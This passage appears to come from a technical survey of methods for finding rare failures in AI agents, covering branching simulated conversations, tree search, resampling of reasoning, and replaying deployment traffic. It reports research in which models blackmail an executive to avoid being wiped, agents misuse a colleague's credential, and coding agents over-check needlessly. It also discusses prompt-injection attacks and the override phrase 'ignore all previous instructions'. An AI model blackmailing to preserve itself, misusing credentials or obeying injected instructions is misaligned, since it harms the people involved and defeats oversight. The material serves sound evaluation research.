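The main agents tested were GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash. GPT-OSS-120B also simulated the customer. The agents ran at temperature 0 and the customer at 0.7, so most of the variation between runs probably came from the customer.

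A full airline episode took 5,764 tokens on average, of which the agent generated 4,069. With branching, the agent generated 796 fewer tokens and the simulation 564 fewer. Choosing the branch point and writing the three messages took 430 tokens, so the net saving was about 16 percent. These counts must cover only output, since the model that chooses the branch point has to read the whole transcript. The overhead matters even less in money, because a model cheaper than the agent under test can do this extra work.

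The agent's saving was only 20 percent, even though airline branches shared 35 percent of their tokens with earlier runs. This may be because conversations last longer after an awkward message. Akewar and Ranjan found a larger gap between reused and saved work when they made a coding agent recover from simulated crashes. A second checkpoint preserved 42 seconds of work but saved no time, because agents that restarted one step earlier finished just as quickly.

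### Why efficiency rose while coverage first fell

Nakash and colleagues added DIVERT's components one at a time to find out which part helps, using 12 trajectories per task each time. The table gives averages over the three domains for GPT-OSS-120B.

| Trajectories per task | Failures per 100,000 agent tokens | Tasks with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 12 full runs | 13.6 | 78 |
| 8 full runs, 4 branches with natural replies | 15.1 | 75 |
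| 8 full runs, 4 branches with a challenging reply | 15.8 | 80 |
| 8 full runs, 4 branches with the least similar of three challenging replies | 16.2 | 81 |

Branching at the chosen points with natural replies raised the number of failures per token, but the tokens saved by branching could explain the whole increase. If a third of the trajectories each save 20 percent of their tokens, as in the airline tasks, the same number of failures gives a rate of 14.6 per 100,000 tokens. If they each save 45 percent, the average share of reused tokens across the three domains, the rate is 16.0. The observed rate of 15.1 is between these, so it isn't evidence that the agent is more likely to fail from the chosen points.

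Coverage fell because a branch inherits its opening from an earlier run. Some tasks fail only if the conversation starts in a certain way, and eight full runs plus four branches give it 8 chances to start that way instead of 12. Nakash and colleagues report in their appendix that eight full runs exposed failures in about 74 tasks. Four more full runs added about four tasks, while four natural branches added only about one. Correlated continuations caused the same loss of information in the worked example on importance weights.

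Four branches with challenging replies added about seven tasks, so the gain in coverage comes from the new messages. It also holds up when both methods get the same number of agent tokens, which is a fairer comparison than the same number of trajectories:

| Domain | Full runs only | Failing tasks | Full runs with branches | Failing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 8 runs, 1.5M tokens | 41 | 4 runs + 4 branches, 1.4M tokens | 44 |
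| Retail | 8 runs, 2.8M tokens | 88 | 5 runs + 4 branches, 2.8M tokens | 95 |
| Telecom | 8 runs, 3.1M tokens | 92 | 6 runs + 4 branches, 3.0M tokens | 98 |

Branching found failures in about 7 percent more tasks, a modest improvement, and it's unclear how much of that gain required snapshots. Nakash and colleagues didn't compare DIVERT with full runs in which the customer is challenging from the start. Such runs might find as many failing tasks, or they might waste the difficult messages on turns that don't matter.

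### Why the counts are not failure rates in use

Failures were common in this experiment. In a single full run, GPT-OSS-120B failed 32 of the 50 airline tasks, 55 of the 114 retail tasks and 57 of the 114 telecom tasks, or about half overall. We therefore can't tell from these results how well the method would find a failure that occurs once in 10,000 episodes.

Challenging replies also make failure more common. The published totals imply that roughly 60 percent of telecom branches failed, compared with 42 percent of full telecom runs. In retail, the figures were 52 and 43 percent, and the gap in the airline tasks was smaller. These higher figures can't be converted into a failure rate in actual use because nobody knows how to weight the altered messages. The junction chooser also reads how each episode ended before it picks a point, which is a form of hindsight selection even though it doesn't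 favor failed episodes.

Some of the failures may be the simulated customer's fault. Nakash and colleagues used a language model to check whether messages in the airline tasks pursued the purpose of the task. It classified 28 percent of the original messages and 25 percent of the altered ones as not doing so. The alterations therefore didn't make the customer stray further from the task, but roughly a quarter of the messages in each set may not test what the task was meant to test.

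Natural replies from a simulated customer wouldn't solve the problem either. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulated customers were too cooperative, too uniform in style and seldom frustrated, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

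Simulated customers can understate an agent's success on some tasks and overstate it on others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent succeeded 31 percent of the time with participants in the United States on retail tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers. On tasks where it had succeeded 60 percent of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39 percent of the time with people. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67 to 76 percent. DIVERT's challenging messages counteract some of the simulated customers' excess cooperation, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

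### BOA: searching the tree of possible runs

DIVERT changes the customer's messages and lets the agent respond. BOA, which Lin and colleagues propose as a replacement for sampling, leaves the task unchanged and searches through the agent's possible outputs.

BOA builds a tree within each agent turn. It extends the text four tokens at a time and tries up to ten different extensions at each node. To score a node, it generates five 100-token samples from that point and has a language model judge their safety. It explores widely near the beginning of a turn and later favours the branches that look most dangerous. When a branch ends in a tool call, BOA executes the call, adds the result to the prefix, and starts a new tree for the next turn.

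The search drops branches that are too improbable. Since the probability of any particular text shrinks with every token, a fixed cut-off would exclude all long trajectories. BOA uses a *likelihood budget* instead. Let $L_n$ be the average probability of the first $n$ tokens, taken over trajectories that the agent would actually generate. A trajectory $r$ with $n$ tokens is within the budget if

$$P(r) \ge \varepsilon L_n,$$

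where the tester chooses $\varepsilon$, usually well below 1.

This threshold is stricter than it looks because a few very probable texts dominate the average. Suppose that at each of 100 tokens the agent chooses between a word with probability 0.9 and one with probability 0.1. The average probability of a text is then $(0.9^2 + 0.1^2)^{100} = 0.82^{100}$. A typical text contains ten of the improbable words and is about 300,000 times less probable than this average. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, only texts with six or fewer improbable words are within the budget, and they make up about 12 percent of what the agent writes. An exhaustive search that finds no unsafe trajectory within the budget therefore leaves the other 88 percent unchecked.

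### What the safety score measures

In its formal definition, the safety score is the share of probability within the budget that belongs to safe trajectories:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{r\ \text{safe}} P(r)}{\sum_{r} P(r)},$$

with both sums over all trajectories within the budget. A score of 0.99 would mean that the agent is safe 99 percent of the time, apart from what the budget excludes. But the experiments report the unweighted fraction of *explored* trajectories that were safe.

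The reported fraction of safe trajectories can differ greatly from the weighted score. Suppose an agent refuses a dangerous request 99 percent of the time. An effective search will soon concentrate on the remaining 1 percent. If it ends up with ten refusals and ten unsafe trajectories, the reported fraction is 0.5, while the weighted score is 0.99. A better search would lower the fraction further without any change in the agent.

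The fraction can also be too high. An agent might carry out the dangerous request in 90 percent of its runs, with nearly the same words each time, and produce many different malformed tool calls in the rest. BOA counts malformed calls as safe because they can't be executed, so the agent would look safe if they made up most of the explored trajectories.

Adding up the probabilities of the distinct unsafe trajectories gives a valid lower bound on the failure probability, but for long episodes the bound is too small to be useful. If the agent gives each of its tokens a probability of 0.9, a particular text of 500 tokens has a probability of about $10^{-23}$, so even a million such texts would add up to only about $10^{-17}$. A better approach would use the search only to decide where to sample. It would estimate the failure rate below each node by ordinary sampling, multiply it by the probability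 of reaching that node, and add the results over a set of nodes that covers every possible run.

### What BOA found

Lin and colleagues ran BOA on four open-weight models (Llama-3.1 8B and 70B, and Qwen2.5 14B and 32B). They report using 72 prompts from Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of risky agent tasks, but they describe selecting six prompts from each of eight risk categories, which makes 48. They chose prompts according to whether all, some or none of the models had been safe under greedy decoding, so the average scores depend on the mix of these three groups.

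Over all prompts, Qwen2.5 (32B) scored 0.53 and Llama-3.1 (70B) 0.52. On prompts where the models had disagreed under greedy decoding, Qwen2.5 (32B) scored 0.55 and Llama-3.1 (8B) only 0.18. These comparisons are hard to interpret because the amount of search was so uneven:

| Model | Tokens per prompt | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 92,900 | 358 s |
| Qwen2.5 (14B) | 6,700 | 122 s |
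| Qwen2.5 (32B) | 12,800 | 139 s |
| Llama-3.1 (70B) | 1,100 | 190 s |

The times are for Nvidia H100 GPUs, with a limit of 600 seconds per prompt. At these speeds, running 72 prompts on each of the four models takes about 16 hours in total. BOA generated over 80 times as many tokens for the smallest Llama as for the largest. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the small model's many invalid tool calls and retries. The largest model's higher score may partly reflect a much shallower search.

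They also used BOA to compare defences against *prompt injection*, in which a tool result contains malicious instructions. Telling the agent not to trust such instructions raised the scores of all four models in seven test cases. A more general safety reminder helped three of them but lowered the score of Llama-3.1 (8B) from 0.40 to 0.33. Removing the sentence that told the agent to ignore all previous instructions made the attacks more effective against every model, perhaps because models learned to recognise that phrase in safety training. Since this last effect appeared in all four models, its direction is credible, but seven cases are too few to establish its size.

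### Whether search should replace sampling

Tree search is clearly better than ordinary sampling for finding one example of a failure. Ordinary sampling can produce the same refusal many times, whereas a tree search can try it once and then explore other branches. If an unsafe action starts with an opening that the agent uses once in a thousand runs, a tester needs about 3,000 ordinary runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing that opening. A search that reaches the opening and scores it as promising may need only a few dozen samples.

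But the experiments don't demonstrate this advantage, because the only baseline was a single greedy run per prompt. Lin and colleagues note that for most models, BOA used as many tokens as 10 to 20 ordinary samples. A fair test would use the same number of tokens for ordinary samples and count the unsafe ones. On the prompts where every model was safe under greedy decoding, 12 percent of the trajectories that BOA explored for Llama-3.1 (70B) were unsafe. If the model failed that often on a given prompt, 15 ordinary samples would have an 85 percent chance of including a failure, so there would be little need for a search.

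Importance sampling is another option besides search and a few ordinary samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), importance sampling with 1,000 outputs gave estimates of harmful behaviour close to those from 10,000 ordinary outputs for most prompts. BOA itself uses sampling to propose extensions and to score them, and it adds a way to decide where the next samples should start.

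### Go-Explore: restarting from an archive

Go-Explore is an algorithm for video games in which a player rarely finds rewards. It keeps an archive of states it has reached, returns to one of them, explores from there, and adds new states to the archive. *Large Empirical Case Study* (Bhatt, Wood and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to look for prompt injections that work against GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, in a simulated environment with files, email and web tools.

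The algorithm needs a rule for deciding when a state is new. One version compared only the names of the tools the agent had used, and the other also compared their arguments, their outputs and recent messages. Bhatt and colleagues ran each version with five random seeds and counted how often a detector raised an alert:

| Rule for a new state | Alerts with each of the five seeds | Mean |
|---|---|---|
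| Tool names only | 2, 0, 1, 3, 3 | 1.8 |
| Tool names, arguments, outputs and messages | 16, 0, 1, 4, 2 | 4.6 |

The second version looks more than twice as good only because of the first seed. Without that seed, both versions average exactly 1.75. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the seed matters more than the settings and that results from a single seed are unreliable.

This undermines most of their other comparisons, which used only that first seed. For example, they report that rewarding the search for promising behaviour cut the number of alerts from 16 to 1. Since the other seeds gave between 0 and 4 alerts without any rewards, the drop could be mostly luck. They also estimate that 70 to 90 percent of alerts were false, so a setting that produces more alerts may just be better at triggering the detector.

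The study didn't compare its method with runs that always restart from the beginning, so it can't show that the archive helped. Graviet and Shah made that comparison, but for solving programming tasks instead of finding failures. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and a million tokens per attempt, fresh restarts succeeded in 17 of 25 attempts, and a search inspired by Go-Explore succeeded in 6. Graviet works at Daytona, whose snapshots the search used, so the company had nothing to gain from this result.

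Their explanation is that the search split its budget among too many short attempts and often returned to states that contained a plausible mistake, which the new agent then built on. Branching might work better for finding failures, where a state that keeps leading to the same mistake is useful. But their simple signs of progress, such as file edits and passing tests, often failed to identify useful states. A tester who ranks states by how dangerous they look could have the same problem.

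### From a discovered failure to a rate

Of these experiments, only DIVERT's supports the claim that branching finds more failures than whole runs with the same amount of compute, and it covers common failures and altered customer messages. A comparable test for rare failures would give branching and full restarts the same number of tokens, repeat both with many seeds, and have people check the failures the judge reports.

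Simulated conversations can't show how often a failure occurs in real ones, so estimating that rate would take a further step. Suppose DIVERT finds that an agent cancels a flight when a customer invents an insurance confirmation number. The tester could describe the situation using only what comes before the agent's decision, for example "the customer claims to have insurance that the record doesn't show". They could then count how often this situation arises in recorded real conversations, and sample the agent's responses from those conversations without changing them.

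## Experiments that resample recorded reasoning and actions

A tester who has a recording of a failure can branch from it to find out which step led to the outcome. This is easiest when the model only reasons and doesn't use tools, because pasting the text back then restores the whole state.

### Keeping a step or regenerating it

As in the credential example at the beginning, the method compares two sets of continuations for each recorded step. One set starts just after the step and so keeps it, while the other starts just before it, so the model generates a new step in its place. The set that starts just after one step can also be used as the set that starts just before the next, so a trajectory with $N$ steps needs only $N+1$ sets.

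In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied this to whole sentences, which are easier to interpret than the single tokens of the forking analysis described earlier. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a DeepSeek model that reasons at length before it answers, on ten difficult mathematics problems that it solves 25 to 75 percent of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect solution and ran 100 continuations at each sentence. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. If continuations average half the length of a solution, this takes about 30 million tokens per solution.

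Comparing outcomes before and after a sentence understates its effect if the model would nearly always write something similar. Let $c$ be the probability that the regenerated sentence means the same as the original. If the success rate is $r_{\text{keep}}$ after the original meaning and $r_{\text{other}}$ after any other, then the identity used earlier for single tokens gives

$$r_{\text{keep}} - r_{\text{before}} = (1-c)\,(r_{\text{keep}} - r_{\text{other}}).$$

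With $c = 0.9$, a sentence that raises the success rate from 10 to 60 percent produces a visible change of only 5 points. Bogdan and colleagues therefore drop the continuations whose new sentence closely resembles the original. They define *counterfactual importance* as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A)\,\bigr],$$

where $S$ is the recorded sentence, $T$ its replacement, $A$ the final answer when $S$ stays, and $A'$ the final answer after regeneration. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}[q\,\|\,p] = \sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$ is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Two sentences count as different if the similarity of their embeddings is below 0.8, the median over all replacements.

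The filter removes the dilution but adds noise. It would leave about 10 of the 100 regenerated continuations in the example, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become unreliable at around that number. Even with all 100 continuations in each group, the difference between two success rates near 50 percent has a standard error of 7 percentage points. Among 144 sentences with no effect, about seven would appear by chance to change the success rate by 14 points or more.

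One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model at first works toward an answer of 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, with no zero in front. From sentence 6 to sentence 12, the chance of a correct final answer falls steadily. In sentence 13, the model sets out to convert the number to decimal first, and the chance rises sharply. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, doesn't detect this rise because the model hasn't yet done the conversion.

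The older method ranks calculations as the most important sentences, while resampling ranks plans and expressions of doubt highest, such as a decision to go back and check. Bogdan and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the same ten problems. A calculation can be essential and still follow almost automatically from an earlier plan. If this also holds for agents, a tester should branch before the reasoning that proposes using a colleague's credential, because the agent may have largely settled on the action before it writes the command.

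### Content that comes back

Regenerating one sentence may not remove its content, since the model can express the same idea a few sentences later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measure this with a score they call *resilience*:

1. Regenerate the text from the chosen sentence onwards.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is most similar to the original.
3. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, add one to the score and regenerate from that sentence onwards.
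4. Stop when nothing in the new text is similar enough.

If the content returns with the same probability $\rho$ each time, the average score is $\rho/(1-\rho)$. Content that returns half the time therefore averages a score of 1, and content that returns 80 percent of the time averages 4. A second measure, *counterfactual++ importance*, replaces the regenerated set with continuations in which the content never returns.

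### Self-preservation and blackmail

Macar and colleagues used both measures on a blackmail scenario adapted from Anthropic's work on agentic misalignment. The model plays Alex, an email assistant at a consulting firm. It reads that the firm will wipe it in seven minutes, at 5 p.m., and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose him.

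Macar and colleagues tested four reasoning models: a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.1 Nemotron Ultra and DeepSeek-R1-0528. For each model, they took 20 responses that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 continuations at each sentence of the reasoning. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the continuations into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

Self-preservation sentences such as "My primary goal is survival" had the lowest resilience in all four models, with scores of roughly 1 to 4. Their counterfactual++ importance was also negligible, at 0.001 to 0.003, while sentences that formed a plan scored higher. Inserting self-preservation sentences barely changed the blackmail rate.

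When two outcomes are about equally likely, a divergence of 0.003 corresponds to a small shift of about 4 percentage points. But a sentence that doubled a failure rate from 1 to 2 percent would produce the same divergence. For rare failures, testers should therefore report the two rates instead of a divergence.

The experiment shows that stating the survival motive adds little to what the prompt already supplies. Removing a sentence about survival leaves the emails announcing the wipe in the prefix, along with the instruction to consider what the model's situation implies for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. The result therefore doesn't show that the models would blackmail Kyle if they faced no threat. Testing whether the threat itself matters would require removing it from the emails and sampling again. Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and caution that a model's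 written reasoning may not match its internal processing.

Plans score high partly because of how the measure is defined. A response that never mentions a plan to threaten Kyle can hardly end in a threat, so keeping only responses without the plan excludes most blackmail. This is a form of hindsight selection, because it chooses continuations by what they later contain. Counterfactual importance, a simpler measure, doesn't select this way, but it was about the same for every kind of sentence. The evidence that plans drive the blackmail is therefore weaker than the evidence that statements about survival don't drive it.

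### Why the model's own text has larger effects

Testers often want to know what would happen if an agent took a particular step, so they write the step themselves and let the agent continue. Macar and colleagues tested how well this works by inserting sentences that might deter blackmail, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. The sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model at other points. For comparison, they sampled new sentences from the model at the point of insertion and kept those with the intended meaning.

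Sentences from the first three sources mostly had little effect on the final blackmail rate. The model's own sentences from the exact point had larger and more consistent effects, and some eliminated blackmail. The results were similar in a second scenario, about whistleblowing, and at randomly chosen positions.

Macar and colleagues also classified what happened immediately after each insertion. The table compares the blackmail scenario with mathematics problems.

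| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, another point | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Same model, same point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored its own sentences less than half as often as the other three kinds. But all four kinds changed the immediate plan about equally often, so the large difference in final outcomes must come mainly from how long the changes lasted or where they led. In mathematics, the model ignored its own sentences most often. The model's own text may therefore have an advantage only in decisions that depend heavily on context.

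Macar and colleagues explain that inserted text often doesn't fit if the model would be unlikely to write it at that point, so the model ignores it or soon returns to its earlier line of thought. In one example, they inserted the handwritten sentence "Actually, I'm not sure about this" after a statement that only Kyle could start the wipe. An email had already stated this, so there was nothing to be unsure about, and the model went on discussing his keycard. By contrast, the model's own sentence "However, that's speculative" followed a far-fetched idea that Kyle's lover might have his passcode. In one continuation after that sentence, the model dropped the idea and considered writing to the board, but in another it carried on reading emails, so a single continuation would have been misleading.

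Sentences composed by an AI agent with access to the model's token probabilities still had less effect than the model's own, so high probability alone doesn't seem to be enough to match them. A sentence sampled in place usually refers to something specific in the preceding text, which may matter more than how predictable its words are.

These results support the earlier advice to force a step with one of the model's own samples instead of handwritten text. If a handwritten step has no effect, that is weak evidence that the step doesn't matter. (The same concern applies to whole prefixes written by another model, which the continuing model may recognise as foreign.)

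### Influences without a single decision

Sometimes no single step accounts for the outcome. Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. They selected 40 questions where the hint made the model choose the suggested wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more often. For each question, they took one chain of reasoning that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, added progressively longer openings from that chain, and sampled 100 continuations from each opening.

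The longer the opening, the more often the model chose the wrong answer, even though it could no longer see the hint. The rate usually rose gradually instead of jumping at one sentence, so a tester looking for one decisive branch point would usually not find one. Some rise would occur without any hint, because the chance of a given answer has to approach 100 percent along any reasoning that ends in it. The gradual shape is more informative because it suggests that the hint influenced many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. Consistent with this, the word "Wait" appeared 30 percent less often with a hint.

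Pooling many recordings can reveal such small effects. In another experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a job applicant. Macar and colleagues generated 500 chains of reasoning for each version of each résumé and ran only one continuation from every sentence. They grouped similar sentences and averaged the change in the interview rate within each group. The earlier calculation of the best number of continuations per prefix implies that this design is good when recordings take little compute to generate.

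For one résumé, noting that the applicant was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered the interview rate by 5.9 points, perhaps because the job didn't require it. For another, two nearly identical sentences listing the applicant's skills were among the most harmful and the most helpful, at −1.9 and +3.7 points, so effects of this size may be mostly noise. The experiment also shows why correlation can't replace resampling. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99 percent of the time but had almost no effect on the decision, because earlier text had already determined it.

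### Silent forks in coding agents

The comparison finds only steps that change the outcome the tester has chosen to measure. *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines decisions that don't affect whether a coding task succeeds. Agents often check more than a task requires, for example by rerunning a test that has just passed. Measured by success rate, this choice has an importance of zero, although the extra checks take time. Luo and colleagues call it a *silent fork*, where some of the agent's possible next actions are proportionate and some aren't, but all have the same chance of success.

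Luo and colleagues recorded Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, on 318 training tasks from 30 code repositories. A rule-based program replayed each successful trajectory, tracked which edits and checks the agent had completed, and marked the first excessive action. This produced 317 forks, most of them within the first few actions. At 316 of them, neither option changed the repository, so the researchers treat the outcome as settled. This inference is based on the immediate actions and isn't quite exact for whole runs, because repeated testing occasionally led the agent to exhaust its time limit or rewrite the test configuration.

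At each fork they sampled 12 alternatives from the same prefix and looked for one that did exactly what the task still required. They sampled only the next action, since the program could judge it without running the episode to its end. If a suitable action has probability 0.2, it appears at least once in 12 draws with probability

$$1 - 0.8^{12} \approx 93\%.$$

Luo and colleagues found at least one suitable action among twelve draws at 264 of the 317 forks, or 83 percent. If every fork had the same probability of a suitable action, that probability would be about 14 percent per draw. Twelve draws are enough here only because suitable actions are common. An action with a 1 percent probability per draw would appear in only 11 percent of sets of twelve.

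Sampling whole runs would be a much less efficient way to get good examples. If an episode contains three forks and the agent acts proportionately at each with probability 0.2, only 0.8 percent of runs are proportionate throughout. Twelve runs would have only a 9 percent chance of including at least one.

Each fork supplied a training pair of one preferred and one rejected action. Where none of the 12 samples was suitable, Luo and colleagues used the final submission from a proportionate run of the same task. They added 190 pairs in which the preferred action was a required check and the rejected action was submitting too early, bringing the total to 507. They trained on 488 of these using direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred action more probable relative to the rejected one.

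The 48 test tasks came from four unseen repositories, and their instructions didn't specify how much checking to do. On these tasks, the share of runs with excessive checks fell from 70.3 to 58.9 percent, and the median time per run fell from 143 to 90 seconds. The success rate was nearly unchanged, at 94.3 percent before and 93.2 percent after. The gain came from fewer repeated tests and minor checks. The share of runs in which the agent ran the entire test suite barely changed, from 53.6 to 52.6 percent.

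Training with the over-defence pairs placed at random turns reduced the rate only to 67.7 percent, 8.8 points higher than the other trained model's rate. With 192 runs per method, the standard error of this gap is about 5 points if the runs are independent, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. Only 21 percent of the random pairs contained an excessive action, which may explain much of the gap.

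Luo and colleagues also tried *reinforcement learning* on whole runs, rewarding only those that succeeded without excessive checks. The rate didn't improve over 12 rounds and ended at 64.6 percent. However, it was 59.4 percent before any training, 11 points below the starting rate in the other comparison. That gap is as large as the gain from training at forks, so the final rates of the two experiments can't be safely compared.

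Other models also check excessively at these forks. Luo and colleagues gave the small model's prefixes to GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3 and sampled four next actions from each. At forks involving the full test suite, with no stated limit on checking, 81 to 91 percent of the actions that tested, checked or submitted were excessive. Continuing another model's prefixes could have influenced this result, but the four models also checked excessively 64 to 98 percent of the time in their own complete runs.

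### How fast branches diverge

Once two runs take different actions, their later steps quickly stop matching. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on live websites. They wanted to compare the model's internal activations between paired runs that differed in one respect, so they removed the agent's original first action from its list of options and ran the agent again.

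| Steps after the change | Same action in both runs | Word overlap between the two pages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.1% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 22.2% | 0.63 |
| 3 | 27.3% | 0.67 |

One step later, the original and altered runs chose the same action in only 28.1 percent of cases, and their pages shared about half their words. Most of the divergence occurred immediately, and agreement didn't fall steadily after that. Aghzal and colleagues give no figures for unaltered reruns, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from the changed action rather than from random sampling or changes to the websites.

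The planned comparison required the two agents to be in matching states. If one agent is reading a list of cars at step 3 while the other is filling in a search form, a difference between their activations can't isolate the effect of the first action. Comparing their third actions has the same problem, because an action that makes sense on one page may be impossible on the other.

Outcomes don't require this matching. Let $F$ be 1 if a continuation contains the failure and 0 otherwise. The effect of taking action $a$ instead of $b$ in state $s$ is

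$$P(F=1 \mid s,a) - P(F=1 \mid s,b).$$

Each probability averages over everything that could follow the action. The runs may visit different pages in a different order, but each either contains the failure or doesn't. The comparison is valid if both sets start from the same state, run to the same limit, and use the same definition of failure.

A later step can also serve as an outcome if it is defined without reference to its position. Bogdan and colleagues measured how much one sentence raised the probability that another would appear anywhere in the remaining text. In a problem about counting the digit 4 in page numbers, a sentence planning the count made a later sentence that started the count 39 percentage points more likely. For a coding agent, a tester could check whether the agent opens the file with the colleague's credential at any later step.

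Because individual runs diverge, a tester can learn almost nothing about a step's effect from one pair of runs. If an action raises the probability of credential misuse from 1 to 5 percent, the tester needs about 280 continuations with the action and 280 without it for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. On a live website, the tester should also alternate between the two sets so that any change to the site during the experiment affects both equally.

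## Replays of deployment traffic with a new model

In the experiments described so far, testers wrote the situations or picked them for a reason, so the results couldn't show how often a failure would occur in use. A developer with records of real conversations can draw situations at random instead. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes OpenAI's method for doing this, Deployment Simulation, which the company made public in June 2026. The method cuts recorded ChatGPT conversations just after a user's message and has an unreleased model write the next response. The share of responses that contain a failure is a forecast of how often the failure will occur after release, which OpenAI can then check against real traffic.

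### How Deployment Simulation works

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent traffic with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and remove everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next response in an environment that resembles the real product.
3. Run an automated audit on the responses to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Write a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, freeze these prompts, and compute the share of responses that each one flags.
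5. After the release, apply the same prompts to real traffic with the new model.

GPT-5 Thinking graded only the last response in each conversation, though for most kinds of deception it also had access to the reasoning behind that response. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories, including hateful content and false claims of having finished a task.

The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4. The sample excluded business accounts, API traffic, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files. The rates therefore mostly describe ordinary chat, where one response may include a web search but seldom a long series of actions.

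The forecast and the realised rate are both based on what the graders flag. A grader that wrongly flags 10 responses in 100,000 does so both before and after the release, so the forecast can look accurate even though both numbers are too high.

### Why the rates need no weights

Let $f_X(h)$ be the probability that the new model $X$ misbehaves in its next response to prefix $h$. The simulation averages this over $D_Y$, the prefixes that occur with the old model $Y$, while the realised rate averages it over $D_X$, the prefixes that occur once $X$ is in use:

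$$r(X \to Y) = E_{h \sim D_Y}[f_X(h)], \qquad r(X) = E_{h \sim D_X}[f_X(h)].$$

Every eligible user message is equally likely to be drawn, whatever happened after it, so the unweighted share of flagged responses estimates $r(X \to Y)$. An exact estimate of $r(X)$ would require weighting each response by $D_X(h)/D_Y(h)$, a ratio nobody knows before the release. Deployment Simulation in effect sets this ratio to one, which is reasonable as long as people use the new model much as they used the old one.

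The result is a rate per response. It can't be read as a rate per conversation, since a long conversation contains many responses, each of which can fail.

Uniform sampling finds rare failures no faster than direct sampling. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit for detecting them at about 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages contains one failure on average and has a 37 percent chance of containing none. If a failure occurs once in ten million responses, a sample of one million has about a 10 percent chance of including it.

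Williams and colleagues also worked out which new kinds of failure their audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic could rule out. They assumed that the audit would detect any failure that appeared at least ten times in the 700,000 conversations. A failure with a rate of 1 in 35,000 would appear 20 times on average, and the probability of it appearing fewer than ten times is only 0.5 percent. The audit found nothing new, so if the assumption holds, a new kind of failure more common than 1 in 35,000 is unlikely. The assumption is hard to test because they knew of only one new kind of failure in the traffic they studied, which appeared with GPT-5.1. An audit of simulated GPT-5.1 responses would have found it before release, but they ran that audit afterwards, and the failure was fairly common.

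### How accurate the forecasts were

Across 60 category-release pairs, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks. Some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times more common than others, so any forecast with roughly the right order of magnitude for each category will correlate strongly with the outcome. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.87 for the simulation and almost the same for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates.

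A more useful test is whether the simulation beats such simple alternatives. Williams and colleagues compared it with two:

- The *previous-rate baseline* assumes that each kind of misbehaviour will be as common with the new model as with the old one.
- The *challenging-prompts baseline* uses OpenAI's standard tests, which consist of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For each category, a line fitted to three earlier models converts the test score into a rate in use.

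They registered the comparison in advance, but the forecasts changed twice. The first set dates from 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. On 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes, they replaced it with forecasts from a more realistic simulation. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two errors that had both made their own method look better. The table gives the p-values for the claim that the simulation is more accurate.

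| Version | Against previous rates | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

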